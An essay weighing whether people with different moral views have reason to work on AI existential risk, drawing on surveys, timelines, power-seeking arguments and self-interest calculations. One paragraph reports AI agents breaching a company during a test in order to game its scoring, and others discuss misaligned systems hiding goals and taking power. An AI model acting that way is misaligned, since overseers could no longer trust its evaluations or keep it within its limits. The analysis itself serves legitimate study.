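# Existential Risk from AI as a Cause for People with Different Moral Views

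## The question and the facts it depends on

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Philosophers, AI researchers and donors have made reducing this risk a cause, meaning a broad problem to which people give money, work or political support. Much of the case for it comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and from strong longtermism, the view that it is the overriding one. Many people hold neither view. They care about their families, everyone now alive, duty and character, the teaching of their religion, or suffering, and they may wonder whether they too have reason to care about AI risk.

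A person deciding where to devote her career or a donation might consider AI risk, global health charities that prevent deaths from malaria and other diseases, and campaigns to get hens and pigs out of cages. Her choice depends partly on her moral theory, a systematic account of what makes acts right or outcomes good. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it, so the people whom extinction would prevent from being born count heavily. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. In the narrow form of that view, only people now alive count, so extinction is as bad as some eight billion early deaths. If she accepts partiality, giving more weight to her own family or country than to strangers, she may start by asking what each cause does for her children.

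Her choice also turns on facts about AI, and there her moral theory cannot help her.

### Four claims, and three meanings of "independent"

People who say that AI risk is worth working on may mean any of four things. The weakest claim is that there is some reason to reduce the risk, which anyone can accept who thinks AI might kill people and that effort might help. A stronger claim is that AI risk is a reasonable cause to choose, so nobody could fault a donor for picking it over malaria. A third, stronger still, is that it is among the best causes. The strongest is that the donor must choose it and would act wrongly by giving her money to hen welfare instead.

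Each stronger claim needs more support. To show that AI risk is among the best causes, one has to know about other causes, such as malaria and the welfare of hens, as well as about AI. To show that she must choose it, one also needs a moral principle that obliges people to take the best option, and many people think that a career is partly one's own to use as one likes. A frightening probability of catastrophe by itself supports only the weakest claim. Arguments in this area often start with such a probability and conclude that people must work on AI risk, but most of what they need to justify is in the steps between.

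The phrase "independent of one's ethical theory" is also ambiguous. It can mean that every moral theory supports the cause, which a single theory on which human extinction would be good is enough to refute. It can mean that most theories support the cause, which requires some way of counting theories. Or it can mean that no particular theory is needed, because a person who rejects longtermism can still support the cause out of duty or self-interest. This last reading is the most modest and the easiest to defend. It allows that some people hold views that give them no reason to support the cause.

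### What has to be true about AI

Whichever route she takes, four factual premises have to hold. AI must be able to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The risk must be large enough and soon enough to matter to her. Extra effort must reduce that risk. And others must not already be doing so much that her contribution would add nothing.

Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe without her effort, and *r* the fraction of that probability her effort removes. She then lowers the risk by *p* × *r*, which is her marginal effect, the difference that one more person's work or money makes. Public argument is almost entirely about *p*, but her reason to join also depends on *r*. Someone who puts *p* at 90% and thinks nothing she could do would change it has less reason to join than someone who puts *p* at 2% and sees an easy way to lower it. If her work speeds up the thing she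 fears, *r* is negative.

### How likely

The largest body of opinion comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the methods *FAQ* by AI Impacts, the research group behind it. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed those invited by mistake.

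The general question asked how likely future AI progress was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania puts the lower quartile at 1% and the upper at 25%, and concludes that the field has no consensus for an outsider to defer to.

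The question's wording matters a good deal to anyone concerned about deaths. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligent AI, summarising the result as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". But the question covered human disempowerment as well as extinction, and the answers don't separate the two. A disempowered humanity might live on, in comfort or in misery. The question also sets no date, so a forty-year-old cannot infer from the answers her own chance of being killed by AI.

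The median answer in the 2023 round was 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* opened with the resulting headlines, which announced a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2% across the 1,321 answers to the general question, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. The mean is far above the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

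Concern probably grew less between the two rounds than the doubled median suggests. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025), the paper on the 2023 round, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The comparable share in 2024 was 51%. People answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next.

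There are other reasons for caution. The survey sampled people who publish at academic venues, so it probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, who publish there less and less. The answers were more than 18 months old when they appeared. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk, unprompted, as their main worry. The two findings are compatible, since a researcher can think an existential disaster is fairly likely, as disasters go, and still worry more about misinformation.

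Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its expert panel to estimate the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate of 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. For the period to 2030, the medians were 0.08% and 1%. The match with the 10% from AI Impacts is a coincidence, because the panel's outcome includes catastrophes that most of humanity survives and excludes cases where humans lose control of AI but nobody is killed.

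People from the AI companies tend to give higher estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to), put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging the three figures would be meaningless because they cover different periods and conditions. Irving's figure comes from a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník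 velkých AI laboratoří*, the makers of the series admit that their sample is not representative. They approached people through their own contacts, and safety staff are over-represented. These staff know the systems well, but many of them took up the work because they were already worried.

Estimates outside the companies vary just as widely. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60% to 80%, others thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, and still others thought nobody knows enough to give a figure. In an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026),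 Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the training data, including published polls, so they should not count as additional evidence of agreement.

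Given these numbers, it is hard to be confident that the risk is negligible. But they do not support a point estimate, because no one has a track record of predicting extinctions, and even the middle half of the researchers' estimates spans a factor of 25.

### How soon, and whether one more person helps

Which kinds of effort are useful depends on when advanced AI arrives. A donation can help this year, while a doctorate begun now becomes useful only in the 2030s. In the AI Impacts surveys, the year by which researchers see an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans moved from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2047 in the 2023 round and 2042 in the latest. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the answer was 2098. Portfolio notes that the survey's authors cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. Anyone who plans around one of these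 dates should know about the other.

By November 2026, part of the debate had moved to much shorter timelines. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and concluded that the company's AI development had very roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion", a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, in 2027. Most people in his circle still think the extreme risks are a few years away and by no means inevitable.

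There is far less evidence about the value of extra effort. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately, and that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Their jobs make them credible sources on whether such tools are missing. Among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, 72% wanted more work on AI safety. But many nonprofits, government institutes, company teams and grantmakers already work on the problem. None of this gives us a value for *r*. Even if a tool is missing, one more donor may not be able to help build it, and our altruist will have to judge particular projects on weaker evidence than a malaria charity could give her.

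### Is the danger human frailty?

Some sceptics accept that AI could do terrible harm and deny that the scenarios of runaway superintelligence deserve much attention. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collected arguments of this kind from the press and rebuilt them premise by premise. They distinguish two paths to extinction: accident or misuse, for instance by someone who uses AI to design a pathogen, and AI systems that pursue goals of their own against human interests. What they call the argument from human frailty favours attention to human failings over attention to the second path. By frailties they mean the ordinary limits of people and organisations, such as ignorance, haste, greed and poor regulation. The argument runs as follows:

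1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by mending the relevant frailties.
3. There are good reasons to mend those frailties anyway.
4. If people can reduce the risk in this way, and have reason to do so anyway, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence and AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues find the last step the least secure, because a reason to do one thing is not by itself a reason to neglect another, and because one may have to study the takeover scenarios themselves to know which frailties matter. They also doubt the opening premise. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous between them, and AI systems now do some of the research. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate and delegating carelessly to machines are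 also frailties. But if every technological harm counts as frailty by definition, the premise is trivially true and gives no guidance on where to put the money. The remedy may also be inadequate, because humanity may get only one chance to respond to a superintelligent system, and because people may be too frail to correct their frailties in time.

These replies refute the conclusion as stated, but a weaker one still holds. Better regulation and more careful companies would do good even if no AI system ever turned against people, which gives someone unsure about takeover a reason to prefer working on them. She would still be working on existential risk from AI, so the argument is more relevant to what to do within the cause than to whether to choose it.

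A related argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop, since it can decline to build the system, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would get round any barrier set up after its creation, because it would be far better than humans at planning and persuasion. Before its creation, they add, people may fail to recognise the danger or to agree on a halt. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Their claim about barriers depends on the definition of superintelligence, though, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that such a system can exist. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger of AI takeover is overblown and, as quoted by TVW, regards centralised control of AI as the greater danger.

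### Would AI systems seek that much power?

A more technical doubt concerns the motive. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given the best-known version of the argument that AI might take power from humanity, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out in six claims about the period to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act.
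2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity is wholly disempowered.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

In Carlsmith's original, each claim is conditional on the ones before it, so the probability that all six are true is the product of their conditional probabilities. For illustration, someone who gives each claim 80% arrives at about 26%, while someone who gives each 50% arrives at about 1.6%. Two people who disagree mildly about every claim can therefore reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of more than 16. Only the sixth claim plainly depends on moral theory, since some views deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe.

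Thorstad disputes the third and fourth claims by challenging the idea they rely on, instrumental convergence, which holds that many kinds of agent will seek power because it helps them achieve whatever they ultimately want. He separates statements that writers often conflate. One is that power would be useful for most goals. Another is that most agents will pursue power, which does not follow from the first because agents have several goals at once. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The argument needs a stronger statement than either of these, that a wide range of AI systems are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

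The usual support for that strong claim is misalignment. In some cases, developers reward a system for a proxy for what they want, and the system learns the proxy. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. In others, a system learns a goal that fits its training but fails elsewhere. One learned to open chests with keys and then hoarded keys. Thorstad accepts all this but objects that it shows mild misalignment in very simple systems. The argument requires systems that have little aversion to disempowering humanity, or that have another goal strong enough to outweigh that aversion. He adds that modern language models understand morality and instructions rather well. He told GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer fast, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research.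 It refused and gave the right reasons. He also argues that the theorems on power-seeking, chiefly those of Alexander Turner and colleagues, do not establish the strong claim.

Thorstad's distinction between useful power and catastrophic pursuit of power seems right, and it is missing from much writing on the subject. The evidence from language models is weaker, because a system can state the correct moral answer and act otherwise. Thorstad also lists the worry that a misaligned system would have reason to hide its goals. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents, which were modern language models, took part in an attack that breached the company Hugging Face during a test. According to SMARTmania's summary of the outside investigation, they did so mainly to find out how the test scored them and game the scoring. This fell far short of seizing power over humanity, so Thorstad's question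 about degree remains open.

There are two other replies to Thorstad. First, Carlsmith's fourth claim requires only some systems to seek power, whereas Thorstad requires a wide range of them to. If one sufficiently capable system is enough, the claim is easier to support, but its supporters must still give a reason to expect one that seeks power. Second, Thorstad shows at most that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion. Someone deciding where to give needs only a probability, and the failure of an argument should lower it, but not to zero. That failure should not change the part of the estimate that comes from engineered pathogens and other misuse, which do not require an AI system to seek power.

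### The same ethics, different facts

Suppose two friends share the same moral view. They count only people now alive, count them equally, and want to prevent as many early deaths as they can. They are considering a project that would remove one ten-millionth of the risk of extinction by AI in their lifetimes. One friend has read the surveys and what insiders say, and she puts that risk at 10%. By her estimate, the project would prevent 80 deaths in expectation (eight billion people × 0.1 × one ten-millionth). The other has read Thorstad and puts the risk at 0.1%, so by his estimate it would prevent 0.8. If the same money would save 20 lives through a malaria charity, she should fund the AI project and he should fund the charity.

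The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. If she came to think that the project removes one billionth of the risk, her figure would also drop to 0.8 and she would choose the charity, as he does, without either of them changing a moral belief.

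## The argument that extinction would end whatever anyone values

The two friends agreed that what matters is preventing early deaths. Other people care most about knowledge, democracy or beauty. One argument for reducing existential risk is meant to appeal to all of them, because none of these things would outlast everyone who could enjoy or practise them. Gavin Leech, posting as technicalities, set out this argument in *Existential risk as common cause* (2018) for readers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible.

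He begins with a woman who thinks that only art makes life worth living. She might spend her days in galleries, earn money in finance to fund artists, or campaign for public arts spending. But she also has a reason to think about the end of the world:

1. Aesthetic experience is good in itself.
2. If life went extinct, all aesthetic experience would stop and there would never be any more.
3. So it is good to reduce the risk, if only to keep art possible.

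The argument does not depend on art. Leech borrows a list of well over a hundred values from Caspar Oesterheld, from abundance and achievement to wealth and wisdom, and invites readers to substitute any of them for art. The list includes greed, envy and racism, since the argument works just as well for values that few people would admire.

The second premise does not hold for everything on the list. If peace is the absence of war, a planet without people is peaceful, and it has no inequality either. The premise holds only for values that somebody has to be alive to realise. Nature, also on the list, raises a different problem, because Leech wrote about the extinction of life, while most discussion of AI risk is about human extinction. He claimed that the man-made risks threaten all life. A commenter objected that small organisms would survive a nuclear winter and that nobody could build a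 pathogen that infects every species, and Leech conceded that he had been thinking of AI and nanotechnology. For someone who values nature, the argument therefore depends on whether an AI system that killed all humans would also destroy other life.

Humanity will also die out some day whatever anyone does. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the heat death of the universe guarantees it, so the catastrophe is *premature* extinction. Preventing that can give the art lover a finite number of extra years of art, and she might lose nothing if humanity gave way to successors who made and enjoyed art.

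Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, also counts a collapse with no recovery and a permanent dystopia. People might still make art in either. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that the field defines existential risk as the loss of huge amounts of value, based on utilitarian and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. Leech's argument avoids this objection when it is limited to extinction, which would end both art and democracy. If it also covers lost potential, people with different values will disagree about what counts as a loss.

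### From "good" to "most important"

Leech admits that the end of the world is, unsurprisingly, bad from many points of view. He wants to show that reducing the risk is the most important thing to do for each of these values. That requires the risk to be likely, near and reducible, and the art lover also has to compare the benefit of reducing it with what she could do for art directly.

Suppose she can spend her career funding artists or working on an AI project. A world-year is all the artistic experience that people now have in a year. Funding artists raises the world's yearly artistic experience by one ten-millionth for 40 years, as if 800 more people had a full artistic life, which adds 4 millionths of a world-year. The AI project removes one ten-millionth of a 10% risk of extinction, so it has a one-in-100-million chance of saving the future of art. The value of that chance depends on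 how much of the future she counts. The figures below are invented and in millionths of a world-year.

| What she assumes | AI project | Funding artists |
|---|---|---|
| Only the next 50 years count | 0.5 | 4 |
| Art would last another 10,000 years | 100 | 4 |
| Art would last another 10,000 years, but the risk is only 0.1% | 1 | 4 |
| Art would last indefinitely, but each year counts 1% less than the year before | 1 | 3.3 |

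The AI project does better only in the second row. Leech thinks it implausible that one lifetime spent directly promoting a good could outweigh all future instances of it, provided one is a consequentialist (someone who judges acts by how good their results are) and gives reasonable weight to future lives. But the project raises the chance of those future instances by only a tiny amount. His condition about future lives is also close to longtermism, so someone who turned to this argument because she rejected longtermism would find much the same view here, applied to art instead of well-being.

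The second row also assumes that art is safe for 10,000 years once this danger has passed. If humanity instead faces the same probability of extinction, *p*, in every century, then surviving this one gives it an expected 1/*p* more centuries, approximately. Her project removes a fraction *r* of this century's risk, so the expected gain is *p* × *r* × 1/*p* = *r* centuries. With her numbers, that is 10 millionths of a world-year, only 2.5 times the gain from funding artists. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth just one century of art.

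This result bears on a change that Leech made to his post. He had originally exempted people who were well over 99% sure that extinction would not happen. Then a reader told him of Ord's argument that such people should care more, because a low risk means a long future. In the constant-risk model, a lower risk leaves less risk to remove but makes the expected future longer, and the two effects cancel out. Optimists therefore have as much reason to act as pessimists, if the same effort removes the same fraction of the risk for both. The conclusion that optimists have more reason to act requires further assumptions, such as that the risk will fall in later centuries.

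The table may also understate the value of funding the artists, since some of them might start a tradition that lasts for centuries. The art lover's choice also depends on what other people will do. In an online discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a participant suggested that preventing extinction attracts a broader coalition than other ways of improving the long-term future, which would make it easier to achieve but leave work on changing values more neglected. Similarly, if people with a hundred different values all have reason to prevent extinction, the art lover can hope that some of them will do it, whereas hardly anyone but art lovers will fund art.

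The least certain part is whether she can reduce the risk at all. Leech grants that humanity has no experience of century-long projects with a single chance of success, but thinks that such a large downside rules out inaction. In the comments he took up Jeff Kaufman's doubt, which he thought decisive for many effective altruists, that anyone can know the work is helping without good feedback. The size of the downside does not answer this doubt, because the worse extinction would be, the more harm is done by work that accidentally raises the risk. Leech gave the doubt as his reason for working on the machine-learning side of AI safety.

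### Honouring a value and promoting it

Leech says his argument applies whatever a person's goal is, but depends on her moral framework. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between honouring a value, which means acting in accordance with it oneself, and promoting it, which means bringing about more of it in the world. Someone who honours honesty tells the truth, while someone who promotes it tries to make the world more truthful and might tell a lie if that would prevent a hundred others.

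A pianist may honour music by playing as well as she can and refusing to degrade it. She can accept that extinction would end music and still deny that preventing extinction is her job, because her value concerns how she plays, not how much music is played in the year 3000. Leech thinks Kantians, Aristotelians and followers of some religions may escape his argument in this way, unless preventing extinction is itself a duty or a virtue, or falls under one such as generosity. There are reasons to think it is or does, but they have to come from within those traditions.

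Leech may be too quick to exempt these people from the argument. The philosopher Theron Pummer holds that any minimally plausible ethics of honouring must include some promotion. Leech replies that such an ethics would be a disguised form of rule utilitarianism, the theory that people should follow whichever rules have the best results. But a person can believe that she must never lie and that she must give some help to people in danger, without basing either belief on the results of following a rule. She would have some reason to reduce the risk of extinction, though probably not one that overrides her other commitments.

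### The exemptions

Leech gave what he called an exhaustive list of people who can ignore his argument. It includes people who are far more than 99% sure that nothing can be done about extinction, and nihilists, who reject the first premise because they deny that anything is good in itself. It also includes people who think that life is bad on balance, or that a future full of suffering would be worse than none.

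Others care about too few people for the argument to work. Egoists care only about themselves, though Leech notes that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks even they have reason to worry. The people Leech calls parochialists think their responsibility to those close to them outweighs any duty to distant others, however many. Neither view requires caring about art in the year 3000. But extinction in their lifetimes would kill them and their families, so they may have a reason to want to prevent it that is not part of Leech's argument.

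Leech nearly exempted people with person-affecting views too, but decided they probably had to act if the chance of extinction within 80 years was high enough, perhaps 1%. One commenter cited a model in which reducing existential risk costs $100,000 per present life saved, compared with $3,500 for a malaria charity. Another cited an estimate of $3 to $1,000 per life for work on AI. The malaria charity is far more cost-effective by the first estimate, but less cost-effective than AI work by the second. Leech conceded that his argument was not conclusive.

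Finally, some people object to the method of decision. They may reject the use of probabilities and expected value (each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, then added up) in moral choices. Or they may be satisficers, who think that beyond a certain amount, more of a good has no moral importance. Whether the argument applies to satisficers depends on the period over which they count. Extinction is a disaster for them if there has to be enough art in every century, but if there only has to be enough in the whole of history, artists such as Bach may already have supplied it.

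*Existential risk as common cause* treats the argument as sound for consequentialists whatever their goal, but some consequentialists could reject it. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* accepts consequentialism and the longtermist's account of what is good, but denies that anyone must choose the option with the highest expected value. It recommends a decision rule that gives extra weight to worse outcomes. Such rules do not favour longtermist projects, and they sometimes favour hastening extinction. So the argument that preventing extinction is "most important" depends on a particular attitude to risk, as well as on the view that we should promote what we value.

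### Suspicious convergence

Leech put his confidence at 70%, which he later described as an intuition about whether all the premises and exemptions were true. He also warned that such convergence is often suspicious when people are trying to persuade themselves or others. Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* explains why with the example of Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor says she cares more about human welfare, Oliver claims that the opera is best for that too.

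Two measures of quality can be correlated without the same option being best on both. Fast runners tend to throw far, but the best sprinter is rarely the best discus thrower, partly because athletes at that level specialise. Even without specialisation, many options score just below the top one on the first measure, and one of them will probably beat it on the second. Lewis concludes that something good for one purpose will often be good for another but will seldom be best for both.

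Leech's cause has to come first on more than a hundred measures, whereas Oliver's opera had to come first on only two. In Leech's defence, his cause has a mechanism that the opera lacks, since every value that needs living people is lost if they all die. This explains why preventing extinction would be *good* for so many values. It can also explain why it would be *best* for so many, but only if the future counts for enough to outweigh the differences between them, as in the second row of the table. Otherwise, we have to compare it with the best direct way to promote each value, and it would be very surprising if work on AI risk came first every time. Eleanor might also ask whether the person making the argument was already working on AI risk before discovering how much it does for art. If so, he could still be right, but she should trust his conclusion less because he could be biased.

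Commenters raised a different weakness, which is that the same form of argument also works in reverse. Suffering is bad in itself, and extinction would end all suffering and prevent any more, so extinction is good, at least in that respect. Leech asked how many people primarily value removing something bad. Michael St Jules replied that even more people object to suffering, cruelty and injustice than share any of the goods, so the question is how much weight each side gets. He added that most people do not think it wrong to have children, which suggests that for them the good outweighs the bad, unless they have not thought about it enough. Leech agreed.

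This reply limits even the modest version of the argument. Someone who loves art and hates cruelty has a reason to prevent extinction, because it would end art, and a reason to welcome it, because it would end cruelty. To weigh these reasons, she needs a view on whether the future will be good on balance, which she can't get from a list of her values.

### Ord's five foundations

Ord also wants to show that people with different moral outlooks can share the concern, but he gives separate reasons where Leech puts different values into one argument. There are five:

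- **The present.** A catastrophe could kill everyone now alive.
- **The future.** It would destroy almost all the happiness, beauty and justice that could ever exist.
- **The past.** It would abandon the projects that earlier generations handed down, and destroy what they built.
- **Civilisational virtue.** Neglecting the risk shows imprudence and impatience in humanity as a whole.
- **Cosmic significance.** If there is no other intelligent life, humanity may be the only part of the universe that can tell right from wrong or come to understand the rest.

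Leech's argument has the same weak points whichever value one puts into it, so anyone who rejects promotion can reject the versions about art and democracy together. Ord's reasons can fail separately. For example, the discovery of intelligent aliens would weaken the last one but not the one based on a debt to earlier generations. His appeal to the past can also persuade people whom Leech exempts, since someone who honours a temple or a language will want to protect it from destruction, whether or not she wants the world to contain more temples.

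But the five reasons overlap, and some are stronger than others. The reasons based on the future and on cosmic significance both depend largely on what humanity might yet achieve. Ord finds the reasons based on the present and the future the most convincing. His reviewer Kritika Maheshwari calls the future his chief reason in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?* She notes that if humanity's potential means every future still open to it, it includes futures with genocide and mass suffering, and losing those is hardly a tragedy. She suggests counting only the good futures. That fixes the definition, but people with different moral views will disagree about which futures to count.

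Maheshwari also doubts that humanity can have virtues and vices, because it cannot make decisions as a group. Ord allows readers to treat civilisational virtue as merely a useful way to diagnose humanity's weaknesses. That may help people identify what to fix, but they need one of the other reasons to explain why fixing it matters. The reason from the present avoids both of Maheshwari's doubts, because it requires only that billions of early deaths would be terrible. But it does not support preventing a loss of potential that harms nobody now alive.

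## Self-interest and care for one's own people

Someone who cares mostly about herself and the people close to her may be unmoved by a figure of eight billion deaths. She wants to know how likely AI is to kill her or her children, and whether she can do anything about it.

### One young man's odds

In *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, the pseudonymous blogger AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022), then a 23-year-old man in the UK, estimated his own odds of dying from AI. It annoyed him that people called AI safety a longtermist cause when he thought AI might well kill him.

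He used a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He took the probability of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives, 7.9%, from Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and his chance of dying of anything else from UK actuarial tables. Over 30 years, his chance of dying came to 3.7% from AI and 5.3% from what he called natural causes. If he died in that time, the chance that AI would be the cause was therefore 3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3), or 41%. No other single cause accounts for more than a quarter of the remaining deaths, so he could call AI his most likely reason to die young.

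The inputs are now old. The blogger gave AGI only a 47% chance of arriving by 2052 (3.7% divided by 7.9%), and many forecasters now expect it sooner. Carlsmith had more than doubled his overall estimate of the risk by the time the post appeared. The blogger's personal guess was 25% instead of 7.9%, which raises AI's share of early deaths in his calculation to 69% if the timelines stay the same. A guess of 1% lowers that share to 8%. As a commenter pointed out, Carlsmith's figure covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so 3.7% is too high as a chance of *death* even for someone who accepts the inputs.

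Another commenter, nostalgebraist, found a mistake in the spreadsheet. The column for natural deaths allowed for the chance that the blogger had already died, but the column for AI did not, so it counted some AI deaths in futures where he was already dead. The blogger replied that the numbers were too small for this to matter much. He was right, because the correction removes at most 5.3% of the AI deaths and leaves the share at about 40%.

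nostalgebraist's other objection is more serious. Anyone who dies young has died of something that kills young people, so AI is bound to look large beside Alzheimer's disease, and so are buses. One could produce an equally striking figure for buses, but it would be no reason to worry more about buses and less about dementia. The 41% could guide the choices only of someone who valued every year until 2052 equally and put no value on his life after that. The blogger largely gave way. He agreed that his figure did not make AI safety a good selfish choice, and said he had wanted to make a fairly obvious point vivid. But he maintained that dying young is worse than dying old, because a person who avoids a bus today may have 60 years left, while a person who avoids Alzheimer's will soon die of something else.

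His reply suggests that the number of years he stands to lose is a better measure. If an AI catastrophe would shorten his life by 40 years on average, a 3.7% chance of one reduces his life expectancy by about a year and a half. That is a large loss, but the estimate is no more certain than the 3.7% it is based on.

Some readers disliked putting a speculative number next to one based on counting deaths. One reader calculated that if the AI risk could be ten times higher or lower, AI's share could be from 6% to 87%. The blogger replied that actuarial tables are forecasts too, since they assume that medicine, war and disease will go on much as before. This is fair, but it does not make the 41% less uncertain.

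The blogger accepted that he had left out other catastrophes. If a disaster kills someone, it hardly matters for his own survival whether it kills everyone or only half the population. One commenter put the annual chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.39%, and a Briton's chance of dying in it at 50%. Over 30 years, that adds a risk of death of about 5.7%, which is higher than the blogger's figure for AI and reduces AI's share to a quarter.

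### From a stake to a reason

Losing a year and a half of expected life gives the blogger a large stake in the problem, but his reason to work on it also depends on how much his own work would lower the risk. If a career in AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, a worker with 40 years left, or about 21 million minutes, gains about two minutes of expected life. The 1 in 10 million figure is invented, but it lets us compare what the same career does for different groups of people.

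| Whom the worker counts | Expected gain from the career |
|---|---|
| Herself, with 40 years left | 2 minutes of life |
| Her two young children, with 80 years left each | 4 minutes of life each |
| A country of 10 million people | 1 life |
| All 8 billion people now alive | 800 lives |

There are much easier ways to gain two minutes. One commenter estimated that a US student has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of dying in a vehicle accident each year. One year of driving carefully enough to cut that risk by 1% would improve her chance of survival more than 16 times as much as her whole career would. AISafetyIsNotLongtermist made the same point by comparing AI risk to climate change, which may affect a person badly even though she can do almost nothing about it alone.

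A selfish person has good reason to want protection. If a law cut the risk from 10% to 9%, she would gain nearly five months of expected life and pay only her share of the cost. She should welcome such a law and, if she is voting anyway, choose the party that promises it. But the law would protect her just as well if other people campaigned for it, so from a selfish point of view she should leave the campaigning to them.

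There are exceptions. The head of a government or a leading AI company might be able to lower the risk by 1 in 1,000, which would add two weeks to her own life expectancy. Others may enjoy the work or earn well from it, though jobs that make AI more dangerous could offer the same. *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* argues that a selfish person might accept far more risk than an altruist would, because AI might also greatly lengthen her life.

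### Children, communities and countries

Most people are neither purely selfish nor impartial, and what their partiality implies for AI risk depends on whom they favour.

Parents' concern is the most intense, but it covers very few people. Suppose a mother values each of her two children's lives a thousand times as highly as a stranger's. By her values, the good that the career in the table does for her children is then worth as much as a 1-in-5,000 chance of saving one stranger. Her children also need care that only she can give, and a demanding career takes time away from it. Being a parent is therefore a strong reason to want the risk reduced, but often also a reason to leave the work to somebody else. Having children also lengthens the period a person cares about. A woman of 60 may expect to die before AI becomes dangerous, but she can hardly expect the same of her granddaughter. Her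 own parents, in their eighties, have few years to lose, and she could do more for them by visiting than by working on AI risk.

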